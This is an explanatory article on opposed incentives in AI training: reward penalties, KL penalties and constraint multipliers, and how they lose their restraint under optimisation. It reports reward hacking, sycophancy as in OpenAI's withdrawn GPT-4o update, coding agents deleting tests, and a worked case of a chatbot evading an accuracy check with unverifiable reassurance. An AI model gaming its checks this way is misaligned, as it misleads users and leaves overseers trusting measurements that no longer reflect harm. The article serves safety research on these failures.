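# Opposed incentives in AI systems and whether they keep restraining under optimisation

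## What an opposed incentive is

Companies that train chatbots usually reward them for answers that users like, and people often like answers that flatter or agree with them. To counter this, a developer can add a reward for accuracy, which opposes the first reward whenever the pleasing answer is false.

This is an opposed incentive, in which the designer keeps a useful but risky incentive and sets another against it. The restrained incentive is the *drive*, here the reward for pleasing users. The *counterweight* is the reward, penalty, goal or agent that the designer deliberately sets against the drive, here the reward for accuracy. Neither word implies that an AI system has wishes. A drive can simply be a number that a training program is designed to increase.

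A designer who could specify exactly what they wanted would not need an opposed incentive. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives chess as a case where this is possible, with one point for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for any other position. For most of the work people give to AI systems, nobody can specify the goal this exactly, so designers use incentives they know are faulty and try to restrain them.

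### From reward to behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of the actions it tries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains it with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat measures the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and earns one point if the room is within two degrees of the target. The rule it uses to choose is its *policy*. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, training makes the choices that led to points more likely, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm.

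In a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company has the model write responses, rates them using several reward signals, and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a common version of this process in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Their model writes sixteen responses to the same prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average and discourages the rest. Only the total score counts, so a response penalised by an opposed incentive still becomes more common if its other rewards bring its total above the average.

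What a system learns can also differ from what its designers rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right.

### Proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

The *true objective* is what the designers want, such as honest and useful answers. They usually cannot measure it in full, so training relies on a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts current proxies by whether the score comes from a reward model (a second model trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer), an AI judge, or a *verifier* (an automatic check such as a set of software tests). All of these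 proxies lose information. For example, a verifier that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives the same score to a sound derivation and a lucky guess.

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective. The standard example is a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the course. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which a proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true objective.

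Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, no such reversal can occur, so some omissions are harmless. But Skalse and colleagues also proved that when all policies are allowed, including those that act partly at random, a proxy and a true objective avoid meeting the definition only if one of them is constant. This is a demanding standard, as they acknowledge, because a pair fails it if a harmful step exists anywhere, even one that training would never take. A counterweight is meant to keep training from taking the harmful steps that exist.

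Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general form of the problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how raising a proxy tends to help the true objective at first and damage it later, once the two stop correlating. Baldo and colleagues saw this in a model they trained to write replies as a clinical counsellor. The reward model's score rose throughout training, while the score on an outside benchmark of counselling quality peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. On creative writing, a separate benchmark score fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8.

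Not every faulty proxy causes this decline. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy which overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. The damage occurs when a proxy rates worse behaviour above better behaviour and training then selects for the worse behaviour.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

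A proxy tends to be most reliable near the behaviour on which its makers built and checked it, so one popular counterweight discourages the policy from moving far from an earlier, trusted model, called the *reference model*. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible output, it takes the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, then averages these logarithms, weighting each output by the policy's probability.

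Suppose the reference model flatters the user in 10% of its answers and is frank in 90%, and that after some training the new policy does each half the time. The flattering answers contribute 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.80, to the divergence. The frank ones contribute 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about −0.29, so the total is about 0.51. If flattery rises to 90%, the divergence is about 1.76, and if the policy has not changed, it is zero. A *KL penalty* multiplies the divergence by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward.

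The calculation doesn't depend on which answers are bad. A model that moved from 10% to 50% frank answers would have the same divergence of 0.51. Wahi gives an example with three possible answers, one of which the proxy overrates. A policy with a divergence of 0.013 from the starting point exploits the error more than a policy with a divergence of 0.280, because the first moved towards the overrated answer and the second moved away from it.

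### The forms a counterweight can take

The simplest opposed incentive is a penalty term in the reward. The training score becomes the drive's reward minus a weight times the penalty, and the designer fixes the weight in advance. The KL penalty works this way, as do the penalties of Baldo and colleagues, in which a judge model checks each response for named bad habits and the training program subtracts half a point for each one found. The score still has to include the drive's reward. *RLVP* (2026) trained a system on a penalty alone, with no reward for doing the task, and success fell to zero in every run because the system could avoid breaking rules by doing nothing.

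A designer who does not know the right weight can instead set a limit, such as at most one answer in a hundred containing a false claim. Training then optimises the drive within that limit, and the weight becomes a *multiplier*, which training raises when the system exceeds the limit and lowers when it does not. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rose while a model exceeded its limit on harmful output and fell once the model was under it. The designer still has to choose the limit, and in that experiment a looser limit made the model more helpful but less harmless. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a variant that applies the limit to the drive itself. A trial run finds the reward-model score beyond which further gains no longer reflect real improvement, and later training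 targets that score and no higher.

The opposed incentive may also be a second goal that the system pursues, such as being shut down, alongside the goal of completing its task. Whether this restrains the system depends largely on what it has learned. An agent trained to collect a coin can learn to run right instead, and a system could presumably learn the wrong second goal in the same way.

A rival agent is another AI system that gains by finding fault. Van Roy mentions debate, in which AI systems argue over which of two courses of action is better and a person decides after reading the exchange. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a model that searches for exploits receives less reward when an auditor model finds its behaviour suspicious.

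People and rules within institutions can likewise oppose a company's wish to release a product. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that a new version of its GPT-4o model, whose training included an added reward for users' approval, behaved slightly oddly. The testers were a check on the release but had no power to stop it, and OpenAI launched the new version after user tests looked good. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger.

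### How a balance fails

Suppose a drive and a counterweight are in balance when training begins, so the system does its task and causes little harm. Does the counterweight still restrain the system after training has optimised hard for the two combined? *Optimisation pressure* means how hard and how long training optimises. Good behaviour at the start is weak evidence that the restraint will last, because an early policy has explored few behaviours. There are three possible outcomes.

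The drive can become stronger than the counterweight. Suppose a chatbot loses two points for a false claim, and a flattering falsehood earns one point more than the truth before that penalty. The truth then scores one point higher overall. If further training finds a style of flattery that earns three points more than the truth, the falsehood scores one point higher, even though the penalty still works as designed. A multiplier can respond to this because it rises with the number of violations, but it counts only the violations that somebody measures.

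The system can also satisfy the counterweight without serving its purpose, because a penalty is a measure and Goodhart's law applies to it as much as to the drive. If the accuracy check looks up names, dates and figures, a chatbot can escape it with vague reassurance that contains nothing to look up, which leaves the user no better informed. This is more likely with models that attend closely to how they are scored, and Apollo Research, which carried out the reward-seeking study with OpenAI, reports that reinforcement learning can increase such reward-seeking during training. However, *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a measure can keep working when a model is trained against it, at least for one small model in one coding environment. The study trained the model with a strong penalty from a detector that reads its internal states. Cheating fell from the great majority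 of passing solutions to a small share, and the detector stayed accurate as the model changed.

The remaining possibility is that the system finds actions the counterweight does not cover. Baldo and colleagues saw a very clear example. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, it grew in the same way until they added one for that habit. Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, found a more harmful case when they trained a voice assistant to be brief. Brevity was a sensible check on rambling, but it weakened the assistant's ability to chain several look-ups together, which requires length and which nothing in the reward protected.

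Gaps of this sort can be in the environment as well as in the score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments with loopholes, such as a bug that lets an agent skip the challenge, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. A coding agent that can edit its own tests may delete a test that exposes its mistake. In the four test environments of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models often learned to exploit such flaws without being told to.

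### What would count as survival

An opposed incentive keeps restraining a system if the actual harm, and not only the measured penalty, stays low as optimisation pressure rises. The penalty alone cannot show this, because it can fall to zero either when a chatbot stops misleading people or when it learns to mislead them in ways the check misses.

The test therefore needs a second measure that played no part in training. Wahi cautions that even this is a stand-in, because the true objective is an idealisation, and asks researchers to state what their independent check measures. The choice of check can reverse a result. Li and Shi compared seven models with and without thinking during a conversation. One AI judge rated all seven better with thinking, while a judge from another model family rated all seven worse. The system must also remain useful while harm stays low, or the do-nothing policy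 from the RLVP experiment would pass the test.

By this standard, the penalties of Baldo and colleagues do fairly well. With them, the score on the counselling benchmark peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, a drop of 0.12, compared with 0.32 without them. Even the final score was higher than any the unpenalised model reached. But the score still fell, and training stopped after 200 steps. An experiment can show that a counterweight keeps working up to the pressure applied in it, but confidence beyond that point requires an argument about why the balance holds.

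## Penalties subtracted from a reward

When a training program subtracts a weighted penalty from a reward, the weight sets how much reward offsets each unit of penalty. At a weight of 2, the system has to gain two points of reward to offset one unit. Designers choose a fixed weight based on the behaviour they have seen so far, but training can later produce behaviour that earns far more reward per unit of penalty.

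### Where the balance settles

Let x be how much a chatbot flatters its users, and suppose each unit of flattery earns a reward of a, for a total of ax. Subtracting a penalty of x²/2 with weight λ gives a score of ax − λx²/2. Extra flattery always adds reward at a rate of a per unit, while it adds penalty at a rate of λx, which starts at zero and grows with x. The score is highest where the two rates are equal, at x = a/λ. With a = 2 and λ = 4, the chatbot settles at half a unit of flattery.

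While a stays fixed, longer training does not move this point, because a more thorough search does not change where the score peaks. But a longer search can raise a. If the chatbot finds a style of flattery that pleases users twice as much, a doubles to 4 and the flattery doubles to one unit. The harm may grow faster, and it quadruples if x²/2 is a fair measure of it. Doubling the weight would undo the change, but the designer would first have to learn that a had doubled.

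If the penalty grows linearly with the amount of flattery x, the score is ax − λx, or (a − λ)x, where a is the reward per unit and λ is the penalty per unit. The chatbot avoids flattery entirely while a is below λ, because each unit lowers the score, and flatters as much as it can once a exceeds λ. With λ = 4, a designer would see no flattery at a = 2 or a = 3.9 but the maximum at a = 4.1, so good behaviour in testing does not show how close the chatbot is to switching.

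Suppose a model gives a flattering answer with probability p and a frank one otherwise. Its average score is p times the flattering answer's score plus (1 − p) times the frank one's, which is linear in p. Unless something makes the score nonlinear, as a KL penalty does, training pushes p towards 0 or 1, depending on which answer scores higher.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A balance of this sort seems to have failed in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement with users. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and their relative weights shape how the models behave. The update added a reward for users' approval, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been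 holding sycophancy in check".

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs-up signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs-up signal a weight of w, the frank answer scores 1.0 + 0.2w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9w. The flattering answer wins once 0.7w exceeds 0.4, which happens when w passes about 0.57. At w = 0.5 the frank answer leads by 1.10 to 1.05, and at w = 0.6 it trails by 1.12 to 1.14. Because the model chooses between whole answers, a small change in the weight can reverse its choice.

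OpenAI also reported that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, which is consistent with the same arithmetic. If two new signals each favour flattery by 0.7 and each has a weight of 0.3, either one alone adds 0.21 in favour of flattery, well short of the 0.4 needed. Both together add 0.42. A developer who tested the signals one at a time would see frank answers in both tests, then flattering answers after combining them.

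OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no weights, so the numbers illustrate a mechanism without establishing that it was the cause. The restraint on flattery seems to have been a by-product of a signal that served other purposes, which matters for any weighted balance. OpenAI's launch process had no test that tracked sycophancy, so nobody was measuring how much restraint was left.

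### Length penalties

Researchers have studied penalties on answer length more than most other penalties, because length is easy to count and chatbots trained on human ratings tend to write too much. *ODIN* (2024), from researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, shows how this tendency arises. In its test data, people had preferred the longer of two answers 66% of the time, and an ordinary reward model exaggerated this preference. The model matched people's choice 86.8% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 39.3% of the time, which is below chance, when they had preferred the shorter one.

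The researchers tried subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for every token (a word or piece of a word). They had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with those of the model they started from, and they compared methods at equal average length so that a method got no credit for padding. The length penalty helped, but changing the reward model helped more. They gave the reward model two outputs whose sum had to predict people's preferences, and trained one output to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. They then discarded the length output and trained the chatbot on the other. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while the reward model's accuracy on human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight college students who compared answers also preferred the chatbots trained this way to those trained with a length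 penalty.

The likely reason is that the drive kept changing. As *ODIN* notes, the relationship between reward and length can shift throughout training because the model's answers shift. This means a changes while λ does not, so a fixed penalty per token is right only for a while. Removing the fault from the drive avoids this problem but requires knowing what the fault is, and length was unusually easy to identify.

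Even a well-aimed length penalty leaves other faults in place. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The quality of their models' summaries of Reddit posts rose and then fell as training took the models further from their starting point. Adding a length correction to a 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting point, but did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. They conclude that length is only one of the features such training can exploit. They also found that weaker models relied more on length than stronger ones, so a length penalty may address less of the problem as models improve.

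Developers now use length penalties mainly to save computation, because reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. The drive here is a verifier's reward for a correct answer, and the main danger is that the penalty will damage it, much as the brevity reward damaged Li and Shi's voice assistant. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply mixing a length penalty with a correctness reward often makes models worse. In the standard formula, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 minus a small penalty per token, and a wrong answer receives 0.

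Suppose the penalty is 0.0001 per token. A correct answer of 2,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.8, and a correct answer of 6,000 tokens gets 0.4. On an easy problem that both lengths solve, the penalty favours the short answer, as intended. On a hard problem, suppose the short attempt is right 45% of the time and the long one 80%. The short attempt averages 0.36 and the long one 0.32, so training favours the short attempt even though it is right far less often. *Think Dense, Not Long* identifies this mismatch between penalty and difficulty as one of two main causes of the damage.

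Several methods now vary the penalty with the problem. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Arora and Zanette that compares each correct answer only with other correct answers to the same question. An answer of average length receives half of a set maximum penalty, and one that is a standard deviation longer receives about 73% of it. Since the maximum is at most 1 and no answer ever receives all of it, a correct answer always scores above a wrong one, however long it is. Training might still favour a shorter but less reliable way of working. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) instead multiplies the penalty on correct answers by the share of the model's attempts that solved the problem, raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, a problem that the model solves nine times in ten carries 90% of the penalty, and one it solves once in ten carries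 10%. Answers that reach the length limit before finishing always receive the full penalty, which stops the model from using all the available length on problems it can't solve.

These repairs are sensible, but they depend on a verifier, which chatbot training usually lacks. A verifier makes it possible to detect when the penalty has started to reduce accuracy. A developer who penalises flattery has no equally reliable way to tell when the penalty has begun to suppress deserved praise.

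### Limiting the drive

A designer can also cap the drive instead of changing the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed this for a hypothetical AI powerful enough to pursue a simple goal, such as making paperclips, by taking over the world's resources. They write its objective as U = u − μR, where u measures success at the goal, R measures the AI's impact on the world and μ is the weight on R. They cap u but not R, and they want a value of u close to the cap to be easy to reach.

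The ceiling on u guarantees that any plan with a large enough impact scores worse than doing nothing, which no choice of the weight μ can guarantee by itself. Suppose u can never exceed 1, and doing nothing scores 0 on both u and R. A plan with impact R then scores at most 1 − μR, which is negative once R is larger than 1/μ. With μ = 0.1, no plan with an impact above 10 can beat doing nothing. If u had no ceiling, a plan that made enough paperclips could outweigh any impact.

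A ceiling would restrain an AI much less without a penalty. An AI that was already 99% sure of making its hundred paperclips could still raise its expected score by seizing a second factory in case the first burned down. But any such precaution can add at most 0.01 to the expected score, so with μ = 0.1 it is worth taking only if it adds less than 0.1 to the impact, R. The argument holds only if R captures what people mean by impact, which is a hard problem.

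Ceilings can do harm in ordinary training too. ODIN tested *reward clipping*, which cuts off the reward model's score above a chosen value so that the chatbot gains nothing by scoring higher. A well-chosen cut-off improved results, but one set too low hindered learning because it also removed the reward for answers that really were better. Somebody therefore has to find the point at which higher scores stop meaning better answers, as with the method described earlier that trains towards a target score.

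A gentler option is to make the drive concave, so that each further unit of flattery adds less reward than the one before. If a × ln(1 + x) replaces the drive ax and the penalty stays at λx²/2, the chatbot settles where x(1 + x) = a/λ. When a/λ is 6, it settles at 2 units of flattery. Doubling a raises a/λ to 12 and flattery to 3 units, whereas under the linear drive the same doubling would have raised flattery from 6 units to 12.

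Concave rewards also discourage a system from giving up one goal for another. Suppose a system can score 5 on each of two goals, or 9 on one and 1 on the other. Adding the scores gives 10 in both cases, but adding their natural logarithms gives about 3.2 for the balanced result and 2.2 for the lopsided one.

Some goals have a right amount, and exceeding it is harmful. Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, has argued for modelling these goals on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature or water content within a healthy range. The thermostat in the introduction to reinforcement learning above has such a goal. A simple version uses the reward −k(x − t)², where t is the target and k is the strength of the drive. With a linear penalty λx, the system settles at t − λ/(2k), so doubling k moves it closer to the target but never past it. Of the drives considered here, this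 is the only one that can grow stronger without making the behaviour more extreme than the designer intended. The designer must still set the target correctly, and a system that pursues an unreachable target may do great damage elsewhere, because the reward for missing it has no lower limit.

Current language models may not respect such goals. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave models long-running tasks with targets to maintain or several goals to balance, and found systematic failures that resembled runaway maximisation. The failures tended to appear after the models had done well for a while. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta say they wanted to know whether an old worry about reinforcement learning agents still applied to language models. The results are a reason for caution about telling a model its limit and trusting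 it to stay there. But the tests only gave models these goals as tasks, so they do not show what would happen if developers trained a model on a homeostatic reward from the start, which might teach it to stop at the target.

### Weights that adjust themselves

The methods so far all require someone to choose numbers in advance. *Leash* (2025) trains reasoning models to be brief by treating length as a constraint and adjusting the penalty's weight automatically. According to the paper, fixed weights can't adapt as the model's rewards change during training.

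This is the multiplier introduced earlier. If the designer limits the average cost to d, training alternates between two updates. One improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost, using the current multiplier λ. The other changes the multiplier:

new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − d)

If the result is negative, the program sets λ to zero.

In the flattery example, let the cost be x²/2 and the limit 0.5, so that the chatbot may flatter by at most one unit. With a = 2, the multiplier settles at 2, because flattery, a/λ, is then one unit. When training leads the chatbot to the more pleasing style, a doubles to 4, flattery jumps to two units and the cost rises to 2, four times the limit. With a step size of 0.5, the next update raises the multiplier to 2.75, and the cost falls to about 1.06. The following update raises the multiplier to about 3.03 and lowers the cost to about 0.87.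 This continues until the multiplier approaches 4 and flattery is back to one unit, whereas a fixed weight of 2 would have left it at two.

Dai and colleagues brought this approach to chatbots in 2023 with Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then raised helpfulness while requiring the expected harm score to stay below a threshold. Many later methods follow the same plan and share its main technical weakness, which is that the policy and the penalty multiplier can keep changing in response to each other without settling.

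The policy and the multiplier can oscillate because each takes time to respond to the other. The multiplier keeps rising for as long as the cost is over the limit, so by the time the policy has brought the cost back down, the multiplier may be far too high. The policy then becomes overcautious and the cost drops well below the limit. The multiplier falls, the reward dominates again, and the cycle repeats. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows this in the simplest setting, where the policy and the multiplier are each a single number and the objective is their product. Each pair of updates moves the two numbers at right angles to the direction of the solution, so they circle it and end each step slightly further away. With a step size of 0.1, the distance grows by only half a percent per step, but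 after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times what it was.

The average of all the policies produced during training can still be close to the right answer, but a company releases the final model, which may not be.

Li and colleagues also give an example with two possible answers. The helpful one earns 1 and the safe one earns 0, and the safety constraint allows the helpful answer at most 30% of the time. The starting model already gives it exactly 30% of the time, which is the best possible policy, so training should leave the model unchanged. With the ordinary updates, the model instead keeps oscillating around the solution. To prevent this, they adjust the multiplier using a forecast of the violation, calculated as twice the latest measured violation minus the previous one. The multiplier therefore starts to ease off while the violation is still shrinking. They prove that an idealised version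 converges to the best policy, and that a more realistic version, with a neural network and imperfect estimates, ends up near it. The proofs assume that some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare.

They then trained a chatbot with seven billion parameters, at step sizes chosen to make the ordinary method unstable. Their version met the safety limit, and the ordinary one ended with worse safety scores. However, they judged the finished chatbots with the same kind of helpfulness and harm models they had used in training. The result is therefore good evidence that the multiplier became steadier, but little evidence about whether the chatbot became safer by any outside standard.

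*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) addresses the delay differently, by adding a correction that applies only while the system is over its cost limit. The correction is weaker where the cost is more sensitive to changes in the policy. The paper compares this method with the ordinary multiplier method on nine simulated tasks in which robots had to avoid excessive speed or dangerous areas, all with a cost limit of 25. The ordinary method finished close to the limit on most tasks, with a cost of 24.3 for a four-legged robot called Ant, but finished above it on four. Its highest cost was 30.5, for a swimming robot. The corrected method finished below 25 on every task. On the swimming task, its cost was only 4.8 and it earned more reward than the ordinary method.

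Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, enforce a limit without a multiplier. They apply a fixed weight to the square of any excess over the limit. In the flattery example with a limit of L and a weight of β, the chatbot settles at L + a/(2β). Doubling a doubles only the excess over the limit, and a large β keeps that excess small. Because the weight is fixed, the system doesn't have to keep adjusting to a delayed multiplier. Wolf and colleagues prove that the final policy, not just an average, comes as close as desired to the best result and to the limit, provided the weight suits the accuracy wanted. Their proof covers agents exploring a finite environment, which is very different from training a chatbot.

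### What the weights do in practice

A penalty's weight in the formula may also differ from its actual influence on the model. A common training method compares each response's score with its group's average, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the program adds up the reward and the penalties before this step, the influence of each part depends on its weight multiplied by its spread. If a car's progress along a route varies four times as much between attempts as its record of staying on the road, equal weights give progress four times the influence. Raising one weight also changes the overall spread, which alters the influence of every other part. The paper's solution is to standardise each part separately before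 applying the weights.

They tested this on a model that plans a car's path. The model was rewarded for progress and comfort, and the constraints required the car to stay in the drivable area, avoid at-fault collisions and travel in the correct direction, each in 99% of scenes. The table gives the share of real driving scenes in which the car met two of these constraints, and its progress score.

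| Training method | Stayed in drivable area | No at-fault collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.953 | 0.836 |
| Equal fixed weights, added first | 0.625 | 0.891 | 0.968 |
| Hand-tuned fixed weights, standardised first | 0.765 | 0.932 | 0.890 |
| Multipliers, added first | 0.887 | 0.955 | 0.868 |
| Multipliers, standardised first | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.796 |

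With equal fixed weights, training made the car worse at staying on the road than it was at the start, even though staying on the road was part of its reward. The car gained more from progress than it lost in penalties. With hand-tuned weights that put 80% of the total on the drivable area, the car still ended slightly below its starting level. Only the multipliers improved on that level, though the car made somewhat less progress. The multipliers still fell well short of 99% in these scenes, which the benchmark's makers chose because they were difficult, so a limit that training enforces in one set of situations may not hold in another.

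Girgis and colleagues found a similar pattern in school mathematics problems, where they reversed the usual arrangement by making brevity the objective and correctness one of the constraints. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with weights instead of limits cut its answers to 127 tokens on average and got 77% right. With limits enforced by multipliers, it used 257 tokens and got 89% right. This advantage depended on a seemingly minor step in the calculation. When the program added the signals together before standardising them, accuracy was only 73% under the same limits.

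Even when a multiplier adjusts the penalty weight during training, the designer still has to choose its starting value. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm to complete tasks without hitting obstacles. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, so the multiplier had little time to adjust. On one task, 58% of attempts succeeded without a collision when the multiplier started at 0.2, compared with 38% at 0.1 and 26% at 0.6. In a separate comparison that started at 0.3, letting the multiplier adjust raised collision-free success only from 46% to 48%, and overall success fell from 68% to 60%. At this scale, the starting weight seems to have mattered more than the adjustment.

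### Harm outside the measured cost

Even a multiplier that held the cost exactly at its limit would control only the measured cost. It would also tend to let the system use its whole allowance, because the multiplier falls whenever the cost is below the limit. In a small test by Girgis and colleagues, an agent crossing a grid was allowed to step on lava or let its battery run low at a rate of up to 1%. As the multipliers adjusted, the rate of violations rose towards that limit.

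The chatbot that learns to offer vague reassurance shows how unmeasured harm can grow in the meantime. In this example, an honest answer earns a reward of 1.0 and a pleasing false claim earns 1.5. An automatic check catches every false claim, and the limit is one false claim per hundred answers. Early in training, the chatbot has learned only these two kinds of answer. The penalty multiplier settles at 0.5, so both kinds score 1.0, and the chatbot gives 99% honest answers and 1% false ones.

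Later the chatbot discovers vague reassurance, which scores 1.2 and contains nothing to check. At the current multiplier this beats both honest answers and false claims, so the chatbot switches to it completely. False claims drop to zero, which is below the limit, so the multiplier falls until it reaches 0.3. A false claim then scores 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, the same as vague reassurance. The chatbot ends up giving 99% vague reassurance, 1% false claims and no honest answers.

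The training record would show false claims back at exactly 1%, as required, and a lower multiplier than before, which would normally mean that the limit had become easier to meet. But if the reassurance misleads people, the share of misleading answers has risen from 1% to 100%. Lowering the limit would not help, since the chatbot could meet a limit of zero with reassurance alone. The designer would have to notice the new behaviour and add a penalty for it. OpenAI's launch process lacked a measure of sycophancy in April 2025, so the company would have had to build one before it could apply a multiplier.

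*SafeDojo* shows a milder version of this gap in a working system. Its multiplier acts on collisions predicted by a model, averaged over the riskiest moments of each imagined attempt. At the end of training this average was 0.101, about half the limit of 0.2, but *SafeDojo* states that this does not establish that the robot would keep to a safety limit in use. With the starting weight of 0.2, the arm completed its test task in 74% of attempts but did so without a collision in only 58%, so more than a fifth of its successes involved hitting something. The training labels record whether contact occurred but not how hard it was, so a robot that hit fewer obstacles with much greater force would score as safer.

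## Penalties for moving away from a trusted model

The chatbot that switched to vague reassurance avoided its penalty because the designer had penalised only false claims. A KL penalty penalises a model for moving away from the reference model, so the designer does not have to list the faults. If the reference model seldom gave vague reassurance, a model that gives it in 99% of its answers is penalised for the change even if nobody has noticed the habit.

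The penalty is also simple to add, because the training program only has to run the reference model on each answer and compare the two models' probabilities token by token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as a typical part of training on human preferences.

### The policy that scores best

Training with a KL penalty maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

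where β is the penalty's weight. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control in the mid-2000s, which researchers adapted to language models in 2019.

Write π(y) for the policy's probability of giving answer y, π₀(y) for the reference model's probability and r(y) for the reward. From the definition of the divergence, the objective is the average, over the policy's answers, of a net score:

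r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

An answer's net score falls as the policy gives it more often. If one answer had a higher net score than another, training could raise the objective by moving some probability to it, and the move would narrow the difference. At the optimum, every answer therefore has the same net score. Setting the net score equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

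where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is thus the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as a belief update in which the reference model is the starting belief and the reward is the evidence. The paper also notes that, apart from any effect on reward hacking, the penalty preserves some of the original model's variety and fluency. Without it, the best policy gives only the top-scoring answer, even if the reward measures quality perfectly.

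### How much protection rarity gives

The normalising constant Z cancels when we compare two answers, so the ratio of their probabilities is the reference model's ratio times exp(reward gap/β), where β is the penalty weight. Suppose an exploit is 100,000 times rarer than an honest answer under the reference model and scores one point more. At β = 0.2, the factor is exp(5), or about 148, and the exploit is still about 670 times rarer. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the exploit accounts for about 18% of the two answers' combined probability. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and the exploit accounts for over 99.9%.

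Doubling the reward gap has the same effect as halving β, because only the ratio between them matters. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) likewise divides the whole objective by the scale of the reward, leaving a single relative weight. If a designer tests a model at β = 0.1 and the model finds an exploit worth two points during later training, the designer gets the 99.9% result without changing β. By contrast, in the flattery example with a quadratic penalty, doubling the reward only doubled the flattery.

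The penalty is weak here because it has a ceiling. A policy that always gives an answer the reference model assigned a probability of one in 100,000 has a divergence of ln(100,000), or about 11.5. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.58 points, less than the one point the exploit gains. An exploit a thousand times rarer would add only another 0.35 to the penalty. The reward for an exploit may have no such ceiling, a case covered by theorems about heavy-tailed reward errors.

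The penalty is even smaller for faults that the reference model already has. If the reference takes a shortcut in 20% of its answers, a policy that takes it every time has a divergence of ln(5), or about 1.6, which gives a penalty of 0.08 points at β = 0.05. *ARMOR* (2026), which tested KL penalties in mathematical reasoning, notes that a model can collapse onto a few shortcuts in this way without a high penalty. A penalty weight of 1.0 kept training stable but held the model so close to the reference that it could not improve.

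These figures describe the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. A training program that samples sixteen answers to a prompt will almost certainly miss an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 answers, and it can't reward an answer it hasn't sampled. Over a million samples, the exploit would appear about ten times. A model can therefore behave well for a long time even if β is far too small.

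### An early measurement of the penalty

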